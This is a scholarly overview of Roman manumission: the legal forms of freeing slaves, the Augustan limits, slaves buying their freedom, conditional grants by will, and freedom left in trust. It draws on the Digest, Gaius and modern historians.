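# Roman manumission and the freedman's continuing duties to a former master

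## Slavery and the forms of release in Roman law

Manumission was the act by which a Roman owner freed a slave. An owner who followed the proper form usually made the slave a Roman citizen at the same time, whereas in most Greek cities a freed slave ordinarily became a resident foreigner. Romans called a freed person a *libertus* (freedman) or *liberta* (freedwoman) and distinguished them from the freeborn (*ingenui*). The former owner became the freed person's patron and kept claims on their respect, labour and estate.

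Roman slavery rested on violence. Owners chained, branded and flogged slaves, and courts tortured them. Schermaier (2023) observes in *The Position of Roman Slaves* that most slaves worked on large estates or in quarries and mines. Most of them lived short and miserable lives. Historians dispute what share of slaves ever gained freedom, but many certainly died without it.

An older school of scholars treated manumission as proof that Roman slavery was mild. Mouritsen's *The Freedman in the Roman World* traces this idea through Eduard Meyer, who admired the owners' generosity, and Jérôme Carcopino, who thought Roman good sense had kept masters from cruelty. Moses Finley rejected that picture, and most later historians have sided with him. Keith Hopkins, for example, argued that owners freed slaves out of self-interest. Hopkins's view seems the safer starting point, since owners could withhold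 freedom for as long as they liked.

### The slave as thing and as person

Gaius, a jurist who wrote a students' textbook called the *Institutes* around AD 160, classified slaves as both persons and things. His law of persons opens by dividing all human beings into free and slave, while his law of things lists a slave among tangible objects such as land, clothes, gold and silver. Schermaier doubts that the modern terms "legal subject" and "legal object" can capture this dual classification, because the sharp line between person and thing owes much to Christianity and the Enlightenment.

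An owner could sell, pledge or bequeath a slave, and whatever the slave acquired went to the owner. A slave could not own anything, marry lawfully or, with rare exceptions, bring a lawsuit. But slaves bargained, ran shops and kept accounts, so the jurists had to work out when a slave's deal gave the owner a claim and when it made the owner liable.

Gaius reports that owners among all peoples have the power of life and death over their slaves, but that the emperor Antoninus Pius had restricted it. An owner who killed his own slave without cause was now as liable as a man who killed somebody else's. Poste (1904) omits "without cause" from his English version in *Gai Institutiones*, while Scott (1932) keeps it in *The Four Commentaries of Gaius*, as the Latin requires. Antoninus also ruled that if slaves fled to a temple or to a statue of the emperor, and their master's cruelty proved intolerable,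 he had to sell them, so they remained slaves under a new owner.

The peculium was property that the master legally owned but let the slave manage as if it were the slave's own. The jurist Tubero defined it as what the slave keeps in a separate account with the master's permission, less anything the slave owes the master. Richard Gamauf discusses this definition in Schermaier's volume.

Roman jurists did not consider slavery natural. Florentinus called it an institution of the law common to all peoples, by which one person falls under another's ownership against nature, and Ulpian held that by natural law all men are equal. Neither concluded that owners should free their slaves, but jurists did favour freedom in doubtful cases, a principle they called *favor libertatis*. Stagl, in *Favor libertatis*, counts forty-three passages that invoke the principle by name. He regards it as a real contradiction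 within a slaveholding order, though he concedes that a Marxist would call it a narcotic. The principle helped a slave whose master had left an ambiguous will, or a person whose status was in dispute when equal numbers of witnesses spoke for and against freedom, but it did not help a slave whose owner had never meant to free him.

### The evidence and its gaps

Gaius is the best guide to the law of his own time. Much of the rest comes from the Digest, a compilation of excerpts from earlier jurists that the emperor Justinian issued in AD 533, cited as D. with book, title and fragment. Stagl estimates that about a quarter of its 9,139 fragments touch on slavery. Its fortieth book deals with manumission, and Scott (1932) translated it into English in *The Digest or Pandects*. Justinian's Code collects the rulings of emperors.

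The legal texts on slavery are extensive but lopsided, because jurists wrote about disputes. Schermaier warns that most passages mention a slave only because he was involved in someone's quarrel over a debt or an inheritance, so the reader has to infer the slave's own position. Justinian's compilers also worked some three centuries or more after most of the writers they excerpted, and they altered passages to suit the law of their own day.

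Inscriptions and papyri provide closer evidence of individuals. Papyri from Egypt preserve actual wills, and epitaphs name freedmen in large numbers, though the people who could afford a tombstone had done fairly well. Pierangelo Buongiorno, also in Schermaier's volume, discusses a stone from Rome that P. Aelius Ianuarius, a freedman of the emperor Hadrian, put up for his wife of thirty-one years and two sons, one who died at eleven and another, Censorinus, who was himself an imperial freedman. The inscription does not record the family's status at birth, but Buongiorno infers from the names and dates that the wife had always been free, that Censorinus was born a slave, and that the younger boy was born free after Hadrian had changed the rule on such children.

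Slaves on farms and in mines left hardly any such trace. Literary authors wrote more about freedmen, but with their own prejudices. Mouritsen points out that Petronius's caricature of the rich, vulgar freedman has shaped modern opinion far more than Pliny the Younger's friendlier remarks.

### The rod, the census and the will

Cicero, writing in 44 BC, treated the census, the rod and a will as the only valid ways to free a slave. Owners also released slaves before friends or by letter, but with lesser effect.

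Manumission by the rod (*vindicta*) took the form of a lawsuit. Master and slave went before a magistrate, at Rome normally the praetor, who ran the civil courts. A third man, usually an officer of the court, laid a rod on the slave and declared him free. The master, who had been holding the slave by the hand, let go to show that he agreed, and the magistrate confirmed the result. The procedure copied a genuine lawsuit in which someone claimed that a person held as a slave was free, except that here nobody contested the claim, so Poste translates it as "fictitious vindication".

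By the second century AD little ceremony remained. Gaius describes magistrates performing manumissions in the street, on their way to the bath or the theatre. Ulpian, some decades later, recalled allowing one in the country before a praetor who had no lictor (the attendant who carried a magistrate's insignia) with him. Rank still mattered, since a magistrate could not free his slave before a colleague of equal authority, though a praetor could do so before a consul. The jurist Julian was often asked whether a magistrate could preside over the freeing of his own slaves. He replied that his teacher Javolenus had done so in Africa and Syria, and that he had done the same himself as praetor and as consul. The emperor could free a slave by his word alone, without the rod.

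The census was the register of citizens, which the Republic's censors drew up in principle every five years. A slave became a citizen by having his name entered in it with his master's consent. Cicero mentions that it was unsettled whether freedom began with the entry or only with the ritual that closed the census. The slave had to wait for a census, and the last one took place in the 70s AD. Gaius still lists the method almost a century later.

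A master could free a slave in his will with a formula such as *Stichus servus meus liber esto*, "let my slave Stichus be free". The slave became free when an heir accepted the inheritance, not when the master died. If there were several heirs, the first acceptance was enough, although the ordinary rule required all of them to accept. Romans called a person freed this way an *orcinus*, after Orcus, god of the underworld, because the patron was dead. A testator could instead entrust an heir or a friend with freeing the slave later.

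This method suited the owner because he kept the slave's services until he died, could change his mind by changing the will, and left the cost to his heirs. The slave bore the risk that the will would fail for a defect of form, that the heirs would turn the inheritance down, or that somebody would hide the document. Slaves could not sue as a rule, but the emperors Marcus Aurelius and Commodus let a slave complain that someone had suppressed the will that freed him.

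### What release changed

The jurist Paul wrote that manumission was not a change of legal status, because a slave has no status to change. His successor Modestinus wrote that a slave first acquires a status on the day he is freed. From then on the new citizen could own property, make contracts and a will, and go to court. He could marry lawfully, and the children of a marriage between citizens were freeborn citizens under their father's power. He normally took his patron's family name, which is why a man whom Hadrian freed appears on a tombstone as P. Aelius.

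After manumission, the freedman's political rights were still limited and the patron's claims on him began at once. He remained a freedman until he died unless the emperor granted him the fiction of free birth. Mouritsen stresses this lasting status, and argues that modern historians have too readily portrayed the freedman as a familiar social climber, when Romans saw him first as an ex-slave. Any partner or children he had in slavery stayed there until their owner freed them too.

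The state also taxed manumission at 5 percent of the slave's value. The historian Livy dates this tax, the "twentieth on freedom" (*vicesima libertatis*), to 357 BC. Some owners paid it themselves. One surviving will from Roman Egypt, for example, frees a slave and directs that the tax be paid from the estate.

### The limits Augustus set

Two statutes from the reign of Augustus restricted the owner's freedom to free. The *lex Fufia Caninia* of 2 BC capped the number of slaves a person could release by will. Gaius gives the scale, together with a correction to it that only Scott's version includes:

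| Slaves owned | Share the owner could free by will | Never fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | all | – |
| 3–10 | half | 2 |
| 11–30 | a third | 5 |
| 31–100 | a quarter | 10 |
| 101–500 | a fifth | 25 |
| over 500 | 100 slaves at most | 100 |

The last column corrects a flaw in the basic scale, which let an owner of ten slaves free five but an owner of twelve free only a third, or four. Gaius calls that absurd and explains that an owner could always free at least the maximum allowed in the bracket below. An owner of twelve could therefore free five, the same number as an owner of fifteen. Some testators tried to evade the cap by writing the names in a circle, so that no one could tell which slaves came first and which exceeded the limit, but in that case none of the slaves became free.

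The law limiting manumission by will is usually explained as a check on a rapid increase in freedmen, as in the editorial note to Gaius's *Roman Slave Laws*, a selection for students. In 1928 A. M. Duff went much further and blamed mass manumission for diluting the Roman stock and bringing down the empire. Mouritsen rejects Duff's racial thesis. He also objects to the milder terms "excessive" and "indiscriminate" manumission, because they adopt the slave owner's view that some people ought to have stayed slaves. The usual explanation also has a difficulty, because the statute applied only to wills. Gaius says explicitly that a living owner could free his whole household by the rod if nothing else prevented it, and a law aimed simply at the number of freedmen would hardly have allowed that. Concern for heirs, who lost the slaves a dead man freed, may explain the restriction better.

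The *lex Aelia Sentia* of AD 4 applied to releases during the owner's lifetime as well as by will, and its main restrictions were based on age. A slave had to be at least thirty to become a citizen, and an owner had to be at least twenty to free anyone. A boy could therefore make a valid will at fourteen but could not free a slave in it until he was twenty.

An owner could avoid either age rule if he showed good cause before a council and then freed the slave by the rod. At Rome the council consisted of five senators and five knights (the order ranking below the senators). In the provinces it consisted of twenty Roman citizens and sat on the last day of the governor's assize. Gaius's examples of good cause include freeing a natural child, a brother or sister or, if the owner was young, a father or mother. Foster relatives and teachers also qualified, as did a slave of at least eighteen whom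 the owner wanted as his business agent, and a woman whom the owner swore to marry within six months. The Digest adds past services, such as nursing the master through an illness or defending him against robbers. Antoninus Pius ruled that once the council had accepted a cause, nobody could reopen the question. If an owner freed a slave under thirty without going to the council, the slave gained freedom but not citizenship.

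As an exception, an insolvent owner could, without a council, free a slave under thirty by will and make him heir, provided that no other heir accepted. The creditors then sold the estate in the slave's name, so the disgrace of bankruptcy fell on him. Otherwise the statute voided any manumission meant to cheat creditors or, if the owner was himself a freedman, his patron.

The harshest clause of the *lex Aelia Sentia* concerned slaves whom an owner had chained or branded as a punishment, those convicted of an offence after torture, and those sent to fight in the arena. If later freed, they received only the standing of surrendered enemies (*dediticii*), and no statute or imperial ruling offered them a way to become citizens. They could not live within a hundred miles of Rome. Anyone who did faced being sold with his goods, on condition that he never be freed again. The clause applied even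 if the owner who freed the slave was not the one who had punished him.

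## Buying one's own freedom

Many Roman slaves paid for their release, although they legally owned nothing. The money usually came from the peculium, so a master who accepted the price was, in law, taking what he already owned. The jurists knew this but still treated the payment as real. In the second century AD, emperors let slaves enforce some of these deals, though not a bare agreement between slave and master.

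### The peculium as a freedom fund

Ulpian lists movable goods, land, debts owed by outsiders and other slaves among the things a peculium might contain, and those slaves could have a peculium of their own. A poor one might consist of clothes or a few animals. Koops (2020), in *The Practice of Manumission through Negotiated Conditions in Imperial Rome*, counts more than 1,000 passages on the peculium in the Digest. He thinks that most slaves had one, especially where their work was hard to supervise. Some could afford their own burial. A masseur named Arphocras bought space in a communal tomb for 80 denarii and an ossuary for 175.

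Slaves built up the fund from allowances, wages, tips and small trade. Roman authors assumed that they also stole and went hungry to save. Cato the Elder, though a strict master, lent his slaves money to invest in slaves of their own and share in the profit. A slave could later hand over one of these sub-slaves (*vicarii*) instead of cash. The jurists accepted any slave of equal market value as a substitute, and worried only about what happened if the replacement turned out to belong to someone else.

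The master could take the fund back at any time. Koops argues that the master usually had good reason to leave it alone, because a slave saving for freedom worked harder and needed less watching, which was worth more to the master than whatever the slave skimmed off. However, the Roman farming writer Columella advised owners not to let farm overseers trade for their own profit, since it made the accounts harder to settle.

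It is also uncertain how much a slave could save. The historian Keith Bradley, quoted in *Peculium, freedom, citizenship* (Roth 2010), thought that for many slaves the peculium was part of what they lived on rather than a bonus. If so, having a peculium did not mean having savings.

### A promise the master could break

The simplest deal was a bare agreement (*pactio*), in which the slave offered a sum and the master promised freedom. Ulpian held that a slave's contracts created a "natural" obligation. This obligation had some legal effects, but the slave could not sue his master to enforce it. The master could therefore take the money and still keep or sell the slave.

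Two rulings that the emperor Diocletian issued in AD 294 show how little had changed by then. In one, he held that a mistress who had agreed to free her slave after a certain period did not have to keep the bargain. In the other, a master had already taken payment, and Diocletian held that the provincial governor should urge him to keep his promise.

Alfenus Varus, a jurist of the first century BC, discusses the case of a slave who agreed on a price for his freedom and paid it, but whose master died before freeing him (D. 40.1.6). The master's will freed him and left him his peculium. Since he no longer needed the bargain to be free, he asked the heirs to return his money. Koops describes the slave as still owing part of the price, but in Scott's translation he had paid the agreed sum.

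Alfenus answered that it depended on how the master had recorded the payment. If the master had entered it in his accounts as his own, it had left the peculium at once and the heirs could keep it. If he had set it aside as money from the slave until the manumission, it still belonged to the peculium and the heirs had to hand it over. The slave had no control over which method his master used. If he had paid 1,000 sesterces and had 200 left, he would leave with 200 in the first case and 1,200 in the second.

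He was also lucky that his master left instructions in the will. A master's agreement with his slave did not bind the heirs, so without those instructions they could have kept both the money and the slave. A slave who had been promised freedom therefore had good reason to want the promise written into the will as well.

Masters did have reason to fear breaking their word. In AD 61 a slave murdered Pedanius Secundus, the prefect of the city of Rome. The historian Tacitus says that either Pedanius had refused to free the man after agreeing a price, or the two were rivals over a lover. Koops infers from a speech later in the account that Tacitus favoured the first explanation. The senate then debated whether to execute every slave who had been under the same roof.

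### Sale to a buyer who had to free the slave

An owner could instead sell a slave on condition that the buyer free him (*ut manumittatur*), at once or after a fixed time. A free person who sold himself into slavery could also use this arrangement, by having the man who posed as his seller write the release date into the contract. Around AD 178 the emperors Marcus Aurelius and Commodus ruled that a slave became free automatically if the buyer failed to free him as agreed.

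Papinian, a leading jurist of the next generation, applied this rule to a woman whose buyer was supposed to free her after a year. Under the contract, if the buyer did not free her, the seller could seize her or the buyer would owe ten gold coins. When the year passed and the buyer had not freed her, Papinian held that she was free under the emperors' ruling and that the seller could not also collect the money, because he had already got what he wanted.

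The term also stayed in force when a slave changed owners. Gaius Seius bought a woman called Pamphila on terms that he free her within a year, but before the year ended a court found that Seius was himself a slave. The jurist Paul held that Seius's master had acquired Pamphila on the same terms.

In another case, a man named Ilianus bought a woman called Evemeria on such terms and freed her. Years later the Treasury pursued him for debt, and because his property did not cover what he owed, its agent challenged her status. The agent lost, since Evemeria would have become free even if Ilianus had done nothing.

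A slave could wait many years for freedom. A ruling of AD 224 concerns a girl called Firmia, sold at seven on terms that her buyer free her at twenty-five. Papinian considered a sale that set a term of five years before freedom and required monthly payments in the meantime. He did not regard the payments as a condition of freedom, so missing one presumably would not have kept the slave in slavery.

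All of this depended on the seller, who had to want the slave freed or be willing to take money to insist on it. Sometimes a relative paid the owner directly. Papinian held that an owner who took an outsider's money to free his slave could not then refuse, especially if the money came from the slave's brother or natural father.

### Buying oneself through a nominal buyer

The third route benefited the slave most. He could not buy himself, because he could not make a contract of sale with his master, but someone he trusted could buy him with money he supplied and then free him. The Romans called this purchase *suis nummis*, "with his own coins". Kincl (1973), in *Servus suis nummis emptus*, thinks slaves were probably already doing this under the Republic, at first outside the law and only if the master was willing.

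The nominal buyer might keep the slave instead of freeing him. In the 160s Marcus Aurelius and his co-emperor Lucius Verus addressed this risk in a letter to a certain Urbius Maximus, which allowed a slave bought with his own money to demand his freedom.

Ulpian, commenting on the letter (D. 40.1.4), admits that the expression "bought with his own money" is wrong, because a slave cannot have money of his own. He says one has to close one's eyes to that and treat the slave as having paid, since the buyer had not. The test was therefore whether the buyer had spent any of his own money. The price could come from the peculium, a windfall, a friend's generosity or a loan. Ulpian even allowed a slave who had not paid the whole price to make up the difference with his labour.

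He was stricter about timing, requiring the slave and the buyer to intend the arrangement from the start. The buyer could then pay with his own money and recover it from the slave afterwards. But a slave could not wait until a stranger had bought him and then claim freedom by offering to refund the price. Otherwise any slave with savings could have forced any new owner to free him.

The contract did not have to mention freedom. Ulpian reports that the jurists who had considered this question took the humane view, reasoning that the buyer had merely lent his name and lost nothing by freeing the slave. The rule applied whether the buyer was a private person, a city, the Treasury or another slave. If two people bought a slave together and one of them used his own money, the slave could claim freedom only if that buyer was prepared to free him. The letter did not help slaves whom an earlier owner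 had sold or bequeathed on condition that no one ever free them.

A slave who wanted to enforce the bargain complained to the urban prefect at Rome or to the governor in a province. This was another exception to the rule that slaves could not sue. If the slave failed to prove his case, he faced condemnation to the mines, unless his master preferred to have him back. Many slaves with a good claim may well have kept quiet, because they would have had to prove a confidential agreement against a free man who denied it.

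None of this forced the original master to sell. Ulpian considered a slave who asked somebody to buy and free him, and concluded that the request did not bind the master, just as nobody could compel him to sell. Papinian also ruled out forcing a sale through the courts. Roman courts normally awarded money, so a slave's ally might have brought a hopeless lawsuit over the slave's status, lost it and paid the slave's value. Papinian held that the winning master could refuse the money and take the slave.

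A master who agreed to a purchase through a third party did not become the slave's patron and gave up nearly all the claims he would have had on a freedman, so his reasons for agreeing are not obvious. Mouritsen regards the practice as an anomaly. Koops thinks it reflects the bargaining power of certain well-placed slaves, who had money that the master could not easily find and would hand it over only on these terms. That seems plausible for a steward who kept his master's books, but much less so for a cook.

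### What freedom cost

The Digest is nearly useless as evidence for slave prices because its jurists almost always use 10 as a convenient round number. Papyri from Egypt are more useful. In AD 101 the freedom of a seventeen-year-old cost 1,000 drachmae, about a decade after a man of thirty-two had sold for 900. In 221 a woman called Helena, aged thirty-four, gained her freedom for 2,200 drachmae (550 denarii), the same price as a slave of fourteen sold that year.

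The 5 percent manumission tax also provides evidence of what freedom cost. Somebody paid 20 denarii in tax for Antonius Hermes, a man of forty, which implies a value of at least 400 denarii. Koops concludes from such evidence that the price of freedom was in the same range as the market price of a slave, but leaves open whether owners typically charged a premium or gave a discount.

Koops also converts slave prices into wages. The emperor Diocletian's edict on maximum prices, issued in AD 301, capped the price of an unskilled male slave between sixteen and forty at 30,000 denarii and an unskilled day's wage at 20 to 25 denarii. At these rates the slave cost 1,200 to 1,500 days' pay, or 4.8 to 6 years at 250 working days a year. Across all his evidence, Koops finds prices of roughly one to eight years of wages, with most cases nearer five to seven. Skilled slaves cost more but also earned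 more. One doctor recorded on his tombstone that he had paid 50,000 sesterces for his freedom.

The price equaled five to seven years of full wages, but a slave kept only part of what he earned, and no source records how large a part. If he kept a quarter, he would have needed twenty to twenty-eight years to save the price. This makes the forty years served by a character in Petronius's novel, who paid 1,000 denarii, look less like a comic exaggeration.

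Cicero suggests a much shorter wait. In a speech of 43 BC he told the senate that it had endured six years of slavery, longer than careful and hard-working captives usually did. But he was counting from the start of Caesar's civil war, so the number suited his argument. Other evidence points to a conventional age. One epitaph commemorates Ericthonius, who died at twenty-eight and "ought" to have been freed at thirty, the age threshold in the *lex Aelia Sentia*. The word suggests a custom or a promise, though nothing on the stone shows whether he was paying for his freedom.

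### Paying for freedom and again for citizenship

A slave who had bought his freedom still needed something to live on. The jurists held that a slave freed by a living master kept his peculium unless the master took it away, while a slave freed by will lost it unless the will granted it. W. W. Buckland's standard work, *The Roman Law of Slavery* (1908), sets out this distinction, and later scholars often read the distinction as a sign that living masters were generous.

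On the usual view, a slave freed by a living master who did not mention the peculium kept all of it. Roth thinks that master and slave would normally have agreed on a price first. In her example, a slave called Stichus has a peculium of two cows, 100 sesterces and his partner Vicaria. He would hand over the 100 sesterces and leave with Vicaria and the cows. No one needed to state that the remainder was his, because the agreed price already covered what the master wanted. She concludes that slaves freed in a master's lifetime had typically bought their freedom.

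Roth's reading explains the rule well but does not prove how often slaves paid, because the same rule would also work for a gift. Papinian explained it that way, writing that the peculium seems to be a gift when a living master leaves it with the slave, but that an unspoken gift cannot be inferred from a master who has died. Roth has to treat this explanation as a misunderstanding. Her best direct evidence is three papyri that record a release before friends, all of which name a price, but three documents from Egypt cannot show what was usual across the empire.

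Roth then extends the argument to citizenship. A slave freed before friends or by letter became a Junian Latin, free during his lifetime but without Roman citizenship or the power to leave property. The patron usually remedied this by freeing him again, formally. Roth argues that the patron would expect a second payment for this, so the freedman had to start saving again. If he died before this second manumission, the patron took his property anyway.

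This would have been very good for the patron, and it would explain why owners liked informal release. Still, Roth infers the second payment from her account of the first and does not cite a case in which a Latin bought citizenship from his patron. It seems safer to say that the law gave patrons the opportunity to charge twice, and that some probably did.

### Why the Romans freed so many slaves

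Keith Hopkins asked in 1978 why the Romans freed so many slaves, and most historians accept that they did free many. About three-quarters of the funerary inscriptions from Rome concern former slaves. This shows that freedmen were numerous, but they were also unusually eager to put up tombstones, so the inscriptions do not show what proportion of slaves were freed.

Hopkins argued that slaves paid for their freedom, and that the owner could use the money to replace an ageing slave with a younger one. Géza Alföldy had reached a similar conclusion in 1972 from over 1,800 epitaphs. He found that most of the former slaves in them had been freed before thirty, or at the latest between thirty and forty, and argued that any slave could expect to be freed soon after thirty. Koops builds on both, arguing that the owner profited first from the slave's labour, then from the price of freedom, and finally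 from a share of the freedman's estate.

Critics attacked Alföldy's evidence more than the idea of payment. People put up gravestones for the young and for trusted or successful members of the household, so the epitaphs are a poor sample of slaves in general. His figures also cannot hold for women, because births supplied many of the new slaves and the slave population would have collapsed if owners had freed most women in their twenties. Census returns from Egypt suggest that owners there freed men between thirty and forty but women only when they could no longer bear children, though these returns cover just 118 slaves over three centuries.

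Thomas Wiedemann and Mouritsen put more weight on selection and reward. Wiedemann stressed that Roman authors presented freedom as the proper return for faithful service, though this ideal may not have matched what owners did. Some owners did grant freedom as a reward. When the scholar Lenaeus offered Pompey money for his freedom, Pompey freed him without payment in recognition of his learning.

Mouritsen describes manumission as "both very common and very selective", and accepts that it was essentially a financial transaction while giving economic motives a small role. Koops finds this hard to reconcile. Manumission could be both common and selective, since owners could free many of the slaves they knew personally and hardly any of those on distant estates. But a price close to the cost of a replacement explains something that reward alone does not, which is how owners of modest means could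 afford to free a man in his thirties with years of work left. Payment was also a kind of selection, because the owner decided who got the jobs and the peculium that made saving possible.

Koops also counts the terms of release that the jurists discuss in the Digest:

| Terms of release | Fragments |
|---|---|
| Payment of a price | 190 (71 set in the owner's lifetime, 119 by will) |
| Labour owed after release | 101 |
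| A fixed term or a fixed age | 87 |
| Rendering accounts | 66 |
| No condition | 45 (14 in the owner's lifetime, 31 by will) |

These numbers show that the jurists dealt constantly with slaves who had to do something to gain their freedom. As Koops acknowledges, it does not follow that nine releases in ten were conditional, because unconditional gifts rarely led to disputes worth writing about. The numbers also provide little evidence about slaves in mines or on large estates, and Koops limits most of his argument to slaves who were skilled or held positions of trust.

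The figures for how many slaves gained freedom are guesses. Walter Scheidel modelled the slave population by assuming that owners freed 10 to 20 percent of slaves in each five-year age group from twenty-five onwards. About half to three-quarters of those still living would then have been free by fifty. Scheidel chose these rates for his model without a count of freed slaves to base them on, though other historians have used them for lack of anything better. The rates also fit badly with Alföldy's epitaphs. Under Scheidel's rates, only about a quarter of those freed by fifty would have been freed before thirty, whereas Alföldy put that share far higher.

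Historians also disagree about whether owners freed more slaves in their lifetimes or by will. Carroll (2011) follows the older view that wills were the most common route, partly because an owner could secure obedience by threatening to change the will. Roth and Mouritsen favour release in the owner's lifetime. The Digest mentions release by will about four times as often, but lawyers also had more to argue about in wills. In literature and inscriptions, the two appear roughly equally often. Koops doubts that the choice matters much where master and slave had made a bargain. A master could promise to free a slave on payment and put the same terms in his will, in case he died before the slave had finished paying.

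## Freedom granted by will under a condition

A master could free a slave in his will and attach a condition, such as paying the heir ten gold coins, rendering accounts, or serving the heir for another five years. Until he met the condition, the slave was a *statuliber*, a slave with a legal claim to future freedom. The Twelve Tables, Rome's first written laws, already dealt with such slaves around 450 BC.

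The statuliber became free automatically when the condition was met. If the will required him to pay the heir ten coins, he was free as soon as he paid, even if the heir objected. As the dead master's freedman (*orcinus*), he owed the heir far less than a freedman normally owed the person who had freed him.

Until the condition was met, the heir owned the slave. The heir could sell him, or hand him over to someone the slave had injured instead of paying damages, but the slave kept his claim to freedom in either case. The claim became secure only when an heir accepted the inheritance. Ulpian writes in one passage that a slave lost his hope of freedom if someone else acquired him before then, and in another that the hope revived if an heir accepted later.

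A grant of freedom was void if the master demanded an impossibly large sum or set a date that the slave could not live to see, because Julian thought that such a master had never meant to free anyone. Other conditions depended on someone else's actions. A slave who was to be free "if Titius should ascend to the Capitol" stayed a slave if Titius refused to go.

### When the heir got in the way

An heir had a motive to make the condition fail, since he would then keep the slave. The jurists' main answer was to treat the condition as met if the heir prevented the slave from meeting it. An heir who refused the ten coins that the will required the slave to pay therefore lost both the coins and the slave. The same rule applied if the heir stopped the slave from making a required journey, but Papinian and Paul held that a slave kept from going to Capua became free only when he could have got there.

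A case in Scott's translation of the Digest concerns a woman called Arethusa, whose master had freed her on condition that she bear three slaves. Her children would have belonged to the heir, so the condition in effect required her to exchange them for her freedom. Julian held that if the heir gave her a drug to prevent her from conceiving, or caused an abortion, she was free immediately.

The slave also needed money to pay, and jurists let him take it from his peculium. If the heir withheld the peculium, the slave became free. Ulpian discusses a slave whom an heir had sold without his peculium. The sale did not free him, but he became free as soon as he tried to pay and could not use the peculium. Servius, a jurist of the late Republic, went further. If the heir would neither pay what he owed the slave nor collect what outsiders owed the slave, Servius held the heir responsible for the delay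 and considered the slave free, and Ulpian agreed.

The payment had to cost the slave something. Stolen money did not count if its owner could recover it. Nor did money that the heir had given the slave expressly so that he could pay it back, though an outright gift from the heir did count. Alfenus Varus rejected a slave's claim that he had become free by handing the heir more than ten coins in wages. The wages paid for days the slave had spent working elsewhere, and the heir was already entitled to those days.

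The heir could refuse to let the slave work for outsiders, because a slave's labour belonged to his owner, and the slave had no remedy unless the will had told him to pay out of his earnings. Paul adds that interference counted only if the heir meant to prevent the slave's freedom. An heir who kept a slave busy on the farm all year could presumably claim that he had just wanted the work done.

Some wills required the slave to serve the heir for a set number of years before becoming free. Paul counted days of illness towards the term, reasoning that a sick slave was willing to serve, but not days spent in flight. Alfenus held that a slave who owed the heir seven years and ran away for one of them had to make up the missing time. If the heir declined the service, the slave still had to wait until the term ended. But if the heir sold a slave whose condition was to serve him personally, Ulpian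 thought the slave became free at once.

Other conditions still applied after the heir sold the slave. If the slave had paid five of his ten coins before the sale, he paid the other five to the buyer. A payment could be transferred to the buyer in this way, but a personal task such as teaching the heir's son could not. Rendering accounts involved both payment and a personal task, so Ulpian allowed that condition to be divided. The seller could not add harsh terms, such as a ban on ever freeing the slave. The buyer could sue the seller for concealing the condition, or for claiming that the price of freedom was twenty when the will had set it at ten.

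### What the statuliber still lacked

A statuliber had this protection, but Pomponius wrote that he scarcely differed from any other slave. A statuliber faced the same criminal penalties and still had to obey the heir. Papinian wrote that an heir could not damage a statuliber's rights, but this protected only his prospect of freedom under the will.

The delay before the condition was met mattered most for children. A child born before a woman met her condition was the heir's slave, and her later release did not free the child, while a child born afterwards was free. A woman with ten years to serve might therefore leave several children in slavery, and an heir who put off her freedom by a year might gain another. The rule on obstruction covered such a delay only if she could show that he was to blame.

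### Cronion and Calenus

In AD 142 a cavalryman named Antonius Silvanus made his will in his legion's winter camp at Alexandria. He named his son as heir and left legacies of 1,350 denarii, more than four years of a legionary's pay. He also freed his slave Cronion, on condition that Cronion had "handled everything properly" and handed it over to the heir or his agent.

Wiedemann read this as a master rewarding loyalty and presenting himself as kind. Koops reads it as the end of a business relationship. He points out that the words about handling things properly belong with the duty to transfer something, and concludes that Cronion had to account for the property in his care and hand it over. Silvanus did not leave Cronion his peculium, so he could not keep what remained of it after the settlement.

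A will that the jurist Labeo discussed in the time of Augustus freed a slave named Calenus (Galenus in Scott) if it appeared that he had kept his master's accounts diligently. It also let him keep all his own property and gave him a hundred coins. Pomponius, commenting on the case (D. 40.7.21), says that the diligence had to benefit the master and not the slave. This mattered because Calenus managed his master's money alongside his own and could enrich himself by moving money from his master's account to his own. He also had to pay over the balance in good faith. The heirs judged whether he had done so, but they had to apply the standard of a reliable citizen and could not simply declare themselves dissatisfied.

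Heirs needed such a clause because the slave often knew better than they did who owed money, which debts were bad and where the goods were. As Koops explains, the prospect of freedom gave him a reason to tell the truth, and he would remain a slave if the heirs caught him lying. A legacy like the one to Calenus increased the reward. Both sides still took a risk, since a slave who hid money successfully would get both the money and his freedom.

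It also mattered whether a slave had to render his accounts before or after he was freed. A slave named Trophinus had managed his master's affairs, and the master's will asked for his freedom without mentioning accounts. Marcus Aurelius ruled that Trophinus should be freed at once and render his accounts afterwards, because it would be inhumane to delay freedom over money. Ulpian inferred that Trophinus did not have to make good a shortfall, since nobody could sue a freedman over business he had done as a slave. The praetor could still make him give up whatever money and goods he held. A master who wanted the whole balance paid therefore had good reason to make payment a condition of freedom.

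A slave freed on condition that he render accounts could also wait years for his freedom, because the heir could use every unclear entry as an excuse for delay. The jurists Neratius and Aristo therefore let a slave pay what he appeared to owe and give security for the uncertain part, since they thought many slaves would otherwise never become free. Scaevola did not charge slaves with accidental losses in business that the master had approved. He also held that a steward whose master had been too ill to sign years of accounts would be free if he rendered them in good faith and paid what remained. But another steward, Stichus, had left tenants' payments out of the books, secretly opened the warehouses, stolen furniture and clothing, and emptied the cellars, and Scaevola required him to restore all of it before he could be free.

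Koops's reading seems the better one for the condition itself, which concerned property, but it explains less well why Silvanus also had the estate pay the manumission tax. Some testators clearly had both business motives and goodwill. One postponed the freedom of his accountant December and his steward Severus for eight years so that they would go on serving his young son, and in the same will asked the son to treat them with consideration.

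### Freedom left in trust

A testator who asked the heir or another beneficiary of the will to free a slave created a trust (*fideicommissum*), which obliged that person to do so. The slave remained a slave until that person freed him, and that person normally became his patron.

In a trust, unlike a direct grant, a testator could ask his heir to buy and free a slave who belonged to someone else. The owner did not have to sell, but if he was willing and only the price was in dispute, the praetor could set a fair one. An heir or legatee who already owned the slave had to free him after accepting a share of the estate, even if that share was worth less than the slave.

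The jurists had to decide which phrases imposed a duty and which expressed only a hope. They rejected "if my heir should consent", since that left everything to the heir, but accepted "if you think proper", which they took to mean the judgment of a good citizen. One testator wrote that he would have liked to free his slave physicians but was afraid to, because his sister's physicians had left her after she freed them. He recommended his own to his heirs and left the decision to them. Scaevola held that the heirs had no duty to free them.

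A slave with a valid trust could take his owner to court, but the owner might not turn up. In AD 103, under Trajan, the senate addressed this with a decree, the *senatus consultum Rubrianum*. The praetor summoned the person who owed the slave freedom, by notice, edict or letter. If that person refused to appear and the praetor found that the slave was entitled to freedom, the slave became free as though the dead master had freed him directly in the will. He was then the dead master's freedman, so an heir who had refused to appear did not become his patron.

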